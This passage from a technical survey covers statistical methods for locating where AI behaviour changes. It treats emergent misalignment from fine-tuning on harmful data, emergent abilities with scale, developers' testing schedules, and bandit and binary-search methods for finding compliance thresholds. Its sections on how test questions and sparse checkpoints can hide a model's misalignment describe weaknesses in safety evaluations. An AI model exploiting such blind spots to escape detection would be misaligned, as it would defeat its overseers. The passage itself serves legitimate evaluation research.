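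This removes the experiment's main evidence for a one-way change, but it doesn't prove that order is irrelevant. Misalignment could return but take more or fewer steps the second time. To measure that difference, an experimenter would have to locate the switch in each harmful phase, using checkpoints close enough together to tell the two locations apart. They would also need several runs with different random seeds, because two runs in the same order may switch at slightly different steps.

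The safest assumption for an evaluator is that the location of a switch is specific to one training run. A binary search over saved checkpoints can find where that run changed, but the result may not hold for a model trained on the same data in a different order or with answers of a different length.

Rao and colleagues also looked for internal signs of the switch. They fine-tuned the model by training small sets of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. At each step, they compared the direction the added weights had just moved with the direction they moved next. Earlier work on emergent misalignment had found a sharp turn that coincided with the change in behaviour. Rao and colleagues saw a turn around step 200 of the first harmful phase, but it did not match the rise in misalignment. In later phases, the direction oscillated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

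An unreliable internal sign can still be of some use in a search. With CPI's stopping rule, a poor guide can waste samples but cannot make a false report more likely. The results of Rao and colleagues suggest that this sign would waste many samples.

### The share of harmful data

Each share of harmful data tested requires a separate fine-tuning run, so experiments test only a few. In an exploratory experiment on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, bad medical advice made up 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training examples. At 5%, the models' internal activations had moved 28% of the way from those of a model trained only on good advice to those of a model trained only on bad advice, and at 10% they had moved 45% of the way.

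Behavioural tests detected little until much later. With a first set of 400 open-ended questions, AI judges flagged a meaningful share of responses only at 100%. With more revealing questions, found by an automated search, they did so at 50%. The apparent switch was therefore between 25% and 50% rather than between 50% and 100%, although the models were the same.

The activations follow a curve that rises fastest at the start and has no obvious threshold. The curve doesn't measure when misalignment begins, because the distance between activations reflects every difference between the models, including harmless differences in style or vocabulary. However, the models may already have been misaligned at 5% without the tests detecting it, which is a reason to test more thoroughly at low shares.

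Three more fine-tunes would narrow the gap between 25% and 50% to about three percentage points if each one halved it. Halving would work only if the models at either end of the gap behaved clearly differently and random variation between training runs was small compared with that difference. With one model per share, the evaluator can't check how large that variation is.

*Conditional misalignment* also found that the choice of questions can hide a change. In its recipe experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, misalignment rose with the share of harmful recipes when the test prompts contained cues related to the training data, but prompts without such cues revealed much less of it. An adaptive search with ordinary questions could therefore use all its evaluations to measure a nearly flat curve, even though misalignment rose clearly on other prompts.

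*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with equal misalignment rates on the eight standard questions and found that they showed different kinds of misalignment. It also notes that a loss of general ability can resemble misalignment. An evaluator who finds a jump in the misalignment rate as the share of harmful data varies should read some outputs from both sides of the jump before deciding what changed.

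## Comparisons across models of different scale

Testing a new scale means training a new model, so most evidence about the effects of scale comes from models that developers trained for other purposes. Researchers have long disagreed about whether models gain abilities suddenly or gradually as scale increases.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than guessing but larger ones suddenly did much better, and called these abilities emergent. Three-digit addition became a standard example. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, researchers reported that GPT-3 began to add at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that dangerous capabilities might also appear suddenly as developers scale up models, as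 *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which counted an answer with two of its three digits right as a failure. When they gave credit for each correct digit, scores rose gradually with the number of parameters. They also attributed some jumps to small test sets. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all of 100 questions, and would then appear to have no ability at all.

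Wei defended the earlier reports, arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the new account did not explain how to predict which measures would jump, or when.

### How a smooth gain becomes a jump

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism. A benchmark converts a score that changes gradually into a pass or a fail, and the pass rate can then climb like a cliff. Tasks with many steps have the same effect. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability

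p²⁰.

This success rate is about 1% at p = 0.80, 4% at 0.85, 12% at 0.90 and 67% at 0.98. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.3 points to the success rate at p = 0.80 and 15 points at p = 0.98.

A change-point algorithm would give a misleading result here. If p rises in equal steps from 0.80 to 0.98 across ten models, task success rises most between the last two, from 44% to 67%. The algorithm would report a jump there, even though that step in p is no larger than the others. If the largest model were left out, it would instead report a jump between the eighth and ninth models.

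The steep rise can still matter for danger, because harm often depends on finishing the whole task. An attack on a computer network that fails at step 19 may achieve nothing. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders, the attacker may get only one try, and a rise in the success rate from 1% to 67% then turns a negligible threat into a serious one. But if attempts need few resources and nobody notices the failures, an attacker who tries 100 times with the weakest model has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. The dangerous part of the axis then begins much earlier than the success rate for a single attempt suggests.

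Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is most useful for forecasting. An evaluator who measures p, the chance of success on each step, on smaller models can predict the rise in task success while successes are still too rare to measure directly. But the forecast relies on the steps being equally hard and the mistakes being independent. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than p²⁰, and one very hard step can keep success near zero however good the model is at the other 19.

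### Jumps that a smooth score does not remove

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites Schaeffer and colleagues' own count, in which 8% of the BIG-bench tasks with the sharpest jumps remained emergent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported jumps. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures during single training runs. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and the spread of the output distribution, changed abruptly at the same time.

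In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified a cause of such jumps. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct next token stayed very small, then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. This probability is continuous, so the jump did not come from applying a pass mark. However, most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so a climb over several hundred steps would look just as abrupt.

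The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns from 16 attention heads, the components that compute them, into the checkpoint just before the jump. This recovered most of the improvement, good evidence that the jump reflects a change inside the model.

They also used binary search to look for the jump, which needs about eight of the 154 checkpoints in each run. This worked well because they had removed the noise by scoring only the model's most likely next token on a single prompt. They checked that models kept the ability after gaining it. Averaging over several prompts would have blurred the jump a little, because its timing varied slightly between prompts.

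Larger models learned the repetition task earlier on average. All ten runs learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some runs at smaller sizes never did.

### Models of the same size that split into two groups

Zhao and colleagues studied this difference between runs on a much larger scale. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size they used 200 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one with high accuracy on the longer numbers and one with low accuracy.

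As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. It rose suddenly only at the start, when successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded. Runs still fell into two groups, successes and failures, when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error score based on the largest loss on any token of the answer.

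A similar split appeared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model. Its last attention layer and output layer were reset to random values 80 times, and each version was retrained on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already reached that level with 10% questions.

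An experimenter who trained only one model at each share of questions might therefore have found the switch at 10% or at the next share tested, depending on the seed. The same could happen in the harmful-data experiments described earlier.

Training only one model at each size can give a misleading picture of where a dangerous skill appears. Suppose that a training run produces the skill with probability 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% at five increasing sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success, which could lie in any of the four gaps, and a 41% chance of seeing at least one model fail although a smaller one succeeds. Taking more samples from these five models would establish more firmly which have the skill, but the switch could still fall elsewhere in a new set of training runs.

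### Flat steps against a smooth curve

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, came closer to testing the piecewise constant assumption on the scale axis. They collected public leaderboard scores for about 5,000 models and evaluated more than 2,000 themselves. The six benchmarks covered mathematics, science, instruction following and other general abilities. They measured scale as the logarithm of the compute used to train each model's base model, excluding post-training such as instruction tuning.

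Zhang and colleagues estimated the upper range of scores, defined as the level that 98% of models at a given amount of compute do not exceed. They fitted each curve with a loss that penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it. The binned curve divides the axis into intervals with similar numbers of models and gives each interval a constant level. The sigmoid has only four fitted numbers, y₀, L, a and β:

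q(z) = y₀ + L/(1 + exp(−(a + βz))),

where z is the logarithm of compute and β cannot be negative.

They fitted the curves to leaderboard models from one period and tested them on models from the next. The calibration error is the gap between 98% and the share of models at or below the curve. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks and three pairs of periods.

| Curve | Loss on later models (thousandths) | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, later models |
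|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 6.23 | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Binned constant | 5.00 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Flexible smooth curve | 4.92 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 4.93 | 1.8% | 2.2% |

On later models, the sigmoid had a calibration error of 2.2%, compared with 2.8% for the binned curve, but their losses were nearly equal. The binned curve did slightly better within the period used for fitting but not afterwards, which suggests that its separate levels partly fit noise in that period.

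The result weakly favours a smooth curve. Zhang and colleagues set the bin edges to balance the number of models in each bin, whereas a change-point method would choose the edges that best fit the scores. A good fit to a sigmoid does not rule out a jump either, because a sigmoid with a large β is almost a step. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* reports support for the sigmoid form in 47 of 48 comparisons and estimates the sharpness of the curve separately.

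Benchmark scores also average over many questions, which can hide abrupt thresholds on single questions, just as averaging over prompts can in steering experiments. None of the six benchmarks tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, so such compliance could follow a different curve.

### When a larger model scores lower

Zhang and colleagues found that base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. The upper range of scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Part of this difference may be statistical, since the upper range depends on the best of many models while a base model's score depends on one.

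The average can also fall because a smaller share of runs succeed. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell as models grew over some ranges of model size, even though the average among successful runs kept rising.

These reversals can make halving inaccurate. If a mid-sized base model fails at a task that a smaller one can do, the search may place the switch well above the scale of the first model that succeeded. The upper range is safer to search. It is also more relevant to misuse, because it estimates what people can get out of a base model with good post-training. But estimating the upper range at even one amount of compute takes many models.

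### What released models cannot reveal

Larger models are often newer too, and developers train them on different data with different methods, so a comparison of released models can't isolate the effect of scale. Zhang and colleagues estimated the upper range of scores for models with 13 billion parameters at the earliest and latest dates in their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. An evaluator searching for the size at which models can solve such problems would get very different answers at the two dates.

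Measuring scale in compute instead of parameters may reduce this drift, because newer models of a given size often train on more text. On four of the six benchmarks, the curve against compute stayed accurate from one period to the next, with coverage within two percentage points of the target. It was less stable for instruction following and mathematics. Zhang and colleagues warn that the true upper range could be higher than their estimate if a rarely used method achieves better results with the same compute.

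An evaluator can only test model sizes that exist. If the models on either side of a switch differ tenfold in compute, taking more samples from them can't locate the switch more precisely. Many sizes have only one model, so the evaluator can't separate the effect of scale from chance variation between training runs.

Another drawback of halving across model scales is that it starts by testing both ends of the range. The largest model in the range may not exist yet, and a developer who fears a dangerous capability wants to know about it before building that model.

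### How developers space their tests

A developer that trains ever larger models has to decide how often to stop and test. Anthropic's original safety policy, as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to monitor fine-tuning. Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms, so tripling both the compute and the efficiency of the algorithms gives a ninefold increase. The 2024 revision required a full assessment when effective compute had grown more than fourfold or six months had passed since the last assessment.

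Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, bases its timing rules on dates and judgements about risk instead of multiples of compute. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These deadlines apply to publishing, and the tests can be more frequent.

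Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. When a post-training run ends, it tests various checkpoints for a material rise in capability, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It also sets alert thresholds, which should warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

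The further apart the tests are, the lower the alert threshold must be. Suppose that p in the 20-step example rises from 0.80 to 0.98 over a hundredfold increase in compute, by the same amount for each doubling, and that the critical level is a success rate of 50%. With a test at every fourfold increase, the alert threshold must be about 16%, because a model at 16% will reach 50% by the next test. With a test at every sixteenfold increase, it must be about 5%. No such threshold would work for a real jump, because the success rate would not rise beforehand.

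OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a set of automated evaluations before deployment and allows for risk assessment during development, at no fixed interval. OpenAI treats the capability found in one round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may bring out more. In *updating our preparedness framework*, OpenAI explained that it wanted tests it could repeat often because it was improving models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. A schedule based only on training compute could miss such improvements.

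OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have critical cyber capabilities. Partly for this reason, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it conducted smaller training runs and evaluations. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold for critical cyber capabilities. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

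Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level, so the company's public designations show only that the switch lies somewhere between earlier models and Astra. If OpenAI saved checkpoints during Astra's training, it could narrow the range by repeatedly testing the midpoint, much as Baherwani and colleagues did with Pythia, though each test would be far more expensive and noisier.

Later in September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would require a new review for every run, even those that add little compute.

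## Gradual transitions and the search for a tolerance level

Many of the measured curves for steering, prompt examples and scale rise gradually, and a sigmoid often fits them well. A change-point algorithm can still report a location on such a curve, because it does not test whether the curve is flat on either side. Other methods look for the point where the rate crosses a chosen tolerance level, and they work on both gradual curves and jumps.

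### Why every answer counts as correct

Lazzaro and Pike-Burke call the gap between two neighbouring arms a change point if their rates differ at all. Their theory also requires at least two arms in every flat stretch, so it doesn't cover a curve that rises at every arm. Dropping that requirement would make the guarantee trivial for such a curve, because every gap would be a true change point and an algorithm that always named the first gap would be right without taking any samples.

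A logistic curve makes the problem concrete. Let the axis run from 0 to 1, and let the rate at x be

f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − m)/s)),

where m is the point at which the rate is 50% and s now stands for the width of the climb. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.05, the rate rises from 10% to 90% over the middle 22% of the axis. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, it rises from 0.0045% to 0.0055% across the first gap. That gap counts as a change point just as much as the one in the middle.

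CPI does take samples, and it stops only when they show that two neighbouring rates differ, but on a rising curve we already know that they do. CPI also won't necessarily report the steepest gap. Where the rate is 20% or 80%, neighbouring rates differ by about two-thirds as much as they do at the midpoint. At the end of CPI's even phase on this grid, each arm has about 100 samples, so an observed difference near the midpoint has a standard error of seven percentage points. The true difference there is only five points, so the part of the climb that CPI examines next depends largely on chance.

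An evaluator could make a report more informative by requiring evidence that the difference exceeds a chosen size ε. The evaluator would replace the observed difference d with |d| − ε in CPI's stopping statistic, and the proof against false reports would still hold. If ε is ten percentage points, CPI would probably never stop on this curve, which is the right result if the evaluator is looking for a jump of at least that size.

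### How the cost depends on the grid

The steepest slope of the logistic curve is 1/(4s), so with a grid spacing of h, neighbouring rates differ by at most about h/(4s). Putting this difference into the minimum for certifying a jump, with σ = 1/2 and δ = 5%, gives

(8σ²/Δ²) log(1/(4δ)) ≈ 51.5 (s/h)² samples.

With s at 5% of the axis, the minimum is about 1,300 samples for a grid spacing of 1% and 129,000 for a spacing of 0.1%. CPI's cautious threshold would multiply these numbers by about 40. For a real jump, the minimum would be the same on both grids, because refining the grid doesn't make the jump smaller.

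Estimating the midpoint directly takes far fewer samples if the evaluator knows the slope. Near the midpoint, the rate rises by five percentage points for each 1% of the axis. To place the midpoint within 1% of the axis, the evaluator therefore has to estimate a rate near 50% to within five points. The standard error of a rate estimated from n answers is 0.5/√n, so a 95% confidence interval is narrow enough when

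1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.05, or n ≈ 380.

This number depends on the precision the evaluator wants, not on the grid. Locating the midpoint to within 0.1% of the axis would take about 38,000 samples, but few evaluators would need to know a steering strength that precisely. The assumption of a known slope is harder to justify. An evaluator who doesn't know the slope can still search for the point where the rate crosses the tolerance, as long as it crosses only once.

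### Noisy binary search

*Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) studies a row of coins whose unknown probabilities of heads never decrease from left to right. The task is to find where the probability passes a target τ. For an evaluator, the coins are the arms, heads means the model complied, and τ is the tolerance level.

It is hard to tell whether an arm's rate is above or below τ when the two are very close, so the searcher also chooses a margin ε. Two neighbouring arms are a correct answer if the range between their rates overlaps the range from τ − ε to τ + ε. On a slope, this definition accepts any gap where the rate is close to the tolerance, and at a jump past the tolerance, it accepts the gap that contains the jump.

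The simplest method is binary search with repetition, the halving search from the 100-arm example with τ as the cut-off. On the logistic curve with a 1% spacing, a margin of five percentage points around 50% corresponds to about 1% of the axis. Hoeffding's inequality requires 988 answers at each of seven midpoints, about 6,900 in all, for a 5% chance of error. With a 0.1% spacing, the search has ten steps and needs about 10,600 answers.

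Karp and Kleinberg proved that the number of samples need only grow in proportion to log(n)/ε² for n arms and a fixed error probability. Repetition uses slightly more samples because it has to divide the allowed error probability among its steps. But *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) estimates that the constants in both of Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms are so large that repetition is better on every grid of practical size.

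Gretta and Price's algorithm first gives every gap the same probability of containing the crossing. For τ = 50%, it tests the arm nearest the point that divides this probability in half. With a margin of five points, each result multiplies the probability of the gaps on one side by 1.1 and on the other by 0.9. If many arms have rates near τ, the probability may never concentrate on one gap, but the search then spends much of its time among acceptable gaps. The algorithm therefore picks a few of the gaps it visited and runs a smaller search among them.

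For a small ε, the main term in its cost is

(2τ(1 − τ)/ε²) log n,

which is about 920 samples for the logistic example with 101 arms. The remaining terms matter on a grid this small. In simulations with ε = 10%, Gretta and Price found that their algorithm used fewer samples than repetition on grids of at least 1,000 arms, and 2.3 times fewer on a grid of a billion.

Lower tolerances need more samples because the margin must be narrower. Gretta and Price's theorem requires the margin ε to be less than half the tolerance τ, and assumes τ is a constant not close to 0 or 1. With a tolerance of 1% and a margin of 0.4 percentage points, the main term rises to about 5,700 samples.

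### Thresholding bandits

In a thresholding bandit problem, the experimenter must decide which arms have averages above a known level. Garivier, Ménard and Rossi (2017), in *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging*, took their version from phase 1 drug trials. These trials look for the highest dose people can tolerate, taken to be the dose whose rate of toxic reactions is closest to a target, typically 33%. Garivier and colleagues assumed that toxicity rises with the dose and adapted Track-and-Stop to use this.

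They tested the benefit of using the dose order in simulations with δ = 10%. In one case, four of the six doses had toxicity levels just above the target. An algorithm that ignored the order needed about 3,900 samples, while the same algorithm with the order built in needed about 480. In another case, with three doses, the two versions needed about 3,060 and 2,960 samples respectively. Knowing that the curve rises helps most when many arms are close to the tolerance, as they would be on a fine grid over a gradual climb.

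An evaluator with a tolerance level usually wants the last arm below it, rather than the closest arm on either side. Garivier and colleagues solved this version too. If that arm has rate μ, the next arm has rate μ′ and the tolerance is τ, the limiting cost per unit of log(1/δ) is

2σ²/(τ − μ)² + 2σ²/(μ′ − τ)².

The two terms give the best number of samples for each arm. For a jump of size Δ with the tolerance halfway up it, the total is 16σ²/Δ². This is twice the minimum for certifying a change point, because a rival curve can have a different crossing point by differing from the true curve at only one arm, by Δ/2, whereas a rival curve with no jump has to differ at both.

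The formula also shows a weakness of asking for the exact arm. If one arm's rate equals the tolerance, the required number of samples is infinite, because no finite number can show which side of the tolerance the rate is on. Noisy binary search avoids this by accepting any answer within the margin. Garivier and colleagues suggest a similar margin as an extension of their work. In their theory, the size of the grid stops mattering as δ goes to zero, but they doubt that this holds at ordinary values of δ.

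Cheshire, Ménard and Carpentier (2021), in *Problem Dependent View on Structured Thresholding Bandit Problems*, studied the same task under a fixed budget. Their algorithm is a form of halving with backtracking. It goes back a step if the tolerance doesn't lie between the averages at the two ends of the current interval. With T samples on K arms, the probability of misclassifying any arm is at most

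exp(−TΔ²/(48σ²) + 12 log K),

where Δ is now the distance from the tolerance to the nearest rate. When the budget is large, the number of arms hardly matters. The constants are loose, however. In the earlier 100-arm example, where the rate jumps from 5% to 65%, this bound requires about 7,800 samples for an error probability of 5% if the tolerance is 35%. Plain repetition at the same cut-off needed 196.

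Cheshire and colleagues point out that the curve doesn't have to rise everywhere. Their guarantee holds if every arm before the crossing is below the tolerance and every arm after it is above. The rate can rise and fall on either side of the crossing, so this assumption is much weaker than requiring flat stretches or even a steady rise.

If the rate rises above the tolerance and then falls back, the search becomes much harder. Cheshire, Ménard and Carpentier (2020), in *The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, measured an error by how far the misclassified arm's rate is from the tolerance, so mistakes about borderline arms matter little. For a rising curve, the smallest average error any method can guarantee is proportional to √(log K/T). For a curve with a single peak it is √(K/T), almost as bad as the √(K log K/T) for a curve of unknown shape. A narrow band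 of steering strengths that cause compliance therefore still takes many samples to find, even when the tolerance is known.

The table compares four tasks on the logistic curve. The figures for certifying a gap and for finding the last arm below 50% are minimums for any algorithm that must give the exact gap. The other two figures are sample counts sufficient to locate the midpoint within about 1% of the axis.

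| Task | Samples, 1% spacing | Samples, 0.1% spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the steepest gap | 1,300 | 129,000 |
| Find the last arm below 50% | 2,600 | 258,000 |
| Binary search with repetition, margin of five points | 6,900 | 10,600 |
| Estimate the midpoint, slope known | 380 | 380 |

### Staircases and fitted curves

Researchers in medicine and psychology have long looked for thresholds using very few samples. The simplest adaptive method is the staircase, or up-and-down method. In a hearing test, the experimenter makes the tone quieter after the listener hears it and louder after the listener misses it. The loudness ends up hovering around the level the listener hears half the time. The method assumes only that the response rate rises with the setting being varied, which here is loudness.

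A biased coin lets a staircase aim at a rate other than 50%. Suppose an evaluator moves one arm down after each compliance, and after each refusal moves one arm up with probability b. Upward and downward moves balance where the compliance rate p satisfies

p = b(1 − p).

To aim at a tolerance of 5%, the evaluator sets b = 0.05/0.95, so the search moves up after only one refusal in 19 on average. If the search started with no prompt examples and the model refused everything up to 40 examples, reaching 40 would take about 760 answers. The evaluator can avoid many of these by starting with a coarse scan. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* points out that the biased coin design is also inefficient because it uses only the most recent outcomes.

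The most common rule in cancer trials is the 3 + 3 design. According to *Adaptive trial designs*, it treats participants in groups of three, starting at a low dose, and raises or lowers the dose according to the number of toxic reactions. The trial might choose the highest dose with no more than one reaction among six participants. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suggest that such rules may remain popular only because they are easy to explain. These rules are too crude for low tolerances, because a model that complies with 20% of requests has a 51% chance of refusing all of the first three.

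Clinicians start drug trials at low doses to protect participants. A harmful answer from a model tested in a closed setting injures nobody, so an evaluator can start in the middle of the range and use binary search, even where this would be unethical in a trial.

Bayesian methods use all the results so far but assume a shape for the curve. In dose-finding, the continual reassessment method updates a model of the dose-response curve as results come in and chooses the next dose near the estimated target. Fils, Kapessidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Monte Carlo simulation study*, note that earlier statistical work had found this method more precise than either type of staircase.

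QUEST, a method from experimental psychology, usually treats everything about the curve as known except its position. *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method* applies it to smell tests, fixing the slope, the chance of a correct guess and a 1% rate of careless mistakes, then searching for the concentration that people identified correctly 80% of the time. After each answer, QUEST updates the probability of every possible threshold and uses the new estimate to choose the next test. The Ψ method, described in *Validation of a Bayesian Adaptive Estimation Technique in the Stop-Signal Task*, can also estimate other features of the curve. It chooses the test that should provide the most information about them.

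These methods can work with few trials. A study of how older adults perceive motion, *Processing of translational, radial and rotational optic flow in older adults*, limited QUEST to 64 trials, which earlier work had found sufficient in most circumstances. By comparison, an even sweep in *Validation of the adaptive scan method in the quest for time-efficient methods* used 144 trials, 16 at each of nine levels. On the logistic curve above, 64 answers near the midpoint would locate it to within about 2.5% of the axis, if the slope were known.

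At low tolerances, the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the data. The 5% point of the logistic curve lies 2.94s below the midpoint, which is 14.7% of the axis when s = 0.05. An evaluator who trusts the formula can estimate the midpoint from 380 answers and subtract 14.7%. But if the true width is 20% larger than assumed, the result is wrong by about 3% of the axis, however many answers come from the midpoint. Sampling near the 5% point relies much less on the assumed shape. However, the curve is much flatter there, so a precision of 1% of the axis takes about 2,000 answers. Other shapes usually fitted Pinto's steering curves better than a logistic, so an evaluator should be wary of extrapolating from the middle of the curve to a low tolerance.

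### A small jump before a large one

Crossing-point methods are also useful on curves that are piecewise constant. Suppose a model never complies when the prompt holds up to 20 examples, complies 2% of the time with 21 to 80, and complies 70% of the time with more than 80. A search for the largest jump would find the one after 80, but an evaluator with a tolerance of 1% needs the one after 20. Setting the limit at 80 would allow four times as many examples as the tolerance permits, and prompts with 21 to 80 examples would produce about 200 harmful answers for every 10,000 requests.

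The small jump looks extremely expensive if the evaluator uses σ = 1/2 for every arm. The minimum is then about 8,000 samples, compared with seven for the large jump. But as in the earlier example with two jumps, the minimum is much lower once the evaluator allows for the smaller noise at rates near zero. The exact measure of how well one answer separates a true rate p from a rival rate q is the Bernoulli divergence,

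kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

with 0 log 0 counted as zero. A rival that erases the small jump gives the arms at 20 and 21 examples a common rate r. If a share w of the samples comes from 20 examples, each sample provides on average

w kl(0, r) + (1 − w) kl(0.02, r)

of evidence against it. The best division puts 63% of the samples at 20 examples. Even the least conspicuous choice of r then leaves 0.0074 of evidence per sample, so at δ = 5% the minimum is 1.61/0.0074, or about 217 samples. This is still some 40 times the minimum for the large jump, which is about five by the same method.

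Proving that the rate crosses 1% is harder than proving that it changes. The evaluator has to show that the rate is below 1% at 20 examples and above 1% at 21. The divergences are kl(0, 0.01) = 0.0101 and kl(0.02, 0.01) = 0.0039, so the minimum is about 160 samples at 20 examples and 411 at 21, a total of 571. Most of the samples are needed at 21 examples, where the rate is 2%, because occasional compliance would also be fairly likely if the rate were 1%.

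A simple search can come close to this number if the evaluator assumes that the rate is zero before the crossing and at least 2% after it. At each midpoint, the evaluator collects up to 245 answers, moving left as soon as the model complies and right if it refuses every time. An arm at 2% has a 0.7% chance of producing 245 refusals in a row, so the risk of a wrong move over seven steps is at most 5%. On a grid from 0 to 128 examples, the search tests two arms where the model never complies and five where it complies 2% of the time, which takes about 740 answers on average.

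If the rate before the crossing is slightly above zero, the search tends to stop at a point before the crossing. At a true rate of 0.3%, for example, 245 answers have about an even chance of including at least one compliance. This error is on the cautious side for an evaluator setting a safety limit.

MCPI can also find both jumps if the evaluator asks for two, but its published stopping rule would need roughly 400,000 answers to certify the small one. That rule uses the same σ everywhere and a very conservative threshold, so a version designed for scores of 0 and 1 should need far fewer. It would still use some answers to locate the large jump, which the evaluator doesn't need to find.

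### Searching without a tolerance level

An advantage of change-point methods is that the evaluator doesn't have to choose a level in advance. Lazzaro and Pike-Burke note that a known level makes the search easier, because the experimenter can compare every observation with it. Without one, the experimenter has to compare arms with each other. That extra work is worthwhile if the evaluator doesn't know which rate would matter, or is looking for any change in the model's behaviour.

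The location found on a gradual curve also depends on the tolerance chosen. On the logistic curve with s = 0.05, the 1% point lies 23% of the axis below the midpoint, and the 5% point about 15% below it. At a real jump, every tolerance between the levels before and after it gives the same location. An evaluator can therefore tell a jump from a slope by searching for two crossing points, say at 20% and 80%. These are 14% of the axis apart on the logistic curve, but for a jump from 2% to 85% they are both at the jump.

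A coarse grid can also make a steep slope look like a step. With arms at every 20% of the axis, the same logistic curve has rates of 0%, 0.2%, 12%, 88%, 99.8% and 100%. The largest difference between neighbouring arms is now 76 percentage points, and certifying it takes at least about six samples. Reporting that the behaviour switches on between 40% and 60% of the way along the axis is true and useful, even though the curve has no jump. Evaluators who rely on a few saved checkpoints or released models have to use a coarse grid.

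The evaluator runs into difficulty when refining the grid and expecting the large difference to remain between two neighbours. Graf and Thuot partly avoid this because their verification test compares two points at a chosen distance η on either side of the candidate. With η at 10% of the axis, a test centred on the midpoint would find the same 76-point difference on any grid. Their theorem still assumes real jumps, but the evaluator can read a positive result as evidence that the rate changes somewhere between the two points.

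Graf and Thuot also suggest two ways to extend their algorithm to gradual curves. One replaces the comparison of endpoints with a test of whether the rate crosses a threshold, as Cheshire and colleagues do. The other needs no threshold and compares the average rate over a stretch to the left of a point with the average over an equally long stretch to the right. The point counts as a significant change if the difference is large for the length of the stretch. On the logistic curve, the averages over the 20% of the axis on either side of the midpoint differ by 66 percentage points, however fine the grid. Graf and Thuot expect that LCP could find such points, but they leave the proof to future work.

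## Noise in model evaluations

A search for a tolerance level doesn't need flat stretches, but it still assumes that scores are independent and have limited noise. If this assumption fails, an algorithm may give wrong answers more often than δ allows, or need more samples. It may also correctly locate a jump in something other than the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

### Scores without an upper limit

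The standard deviation σ of a pass-or-fail score is at most 1/2, but costs, running times and token counts have no such limit. Suppose an agent spends $2 on most attempts, but one attempt in 100 gets stuck in a loop and costs $200. The standard deviation is then about $20. An evaluator who estimates σ from the first 50 attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no loops, in which case the estimate would be almost zero. The next loop would then look like overwhelming evidence of a jump, so the error guarantee fails.

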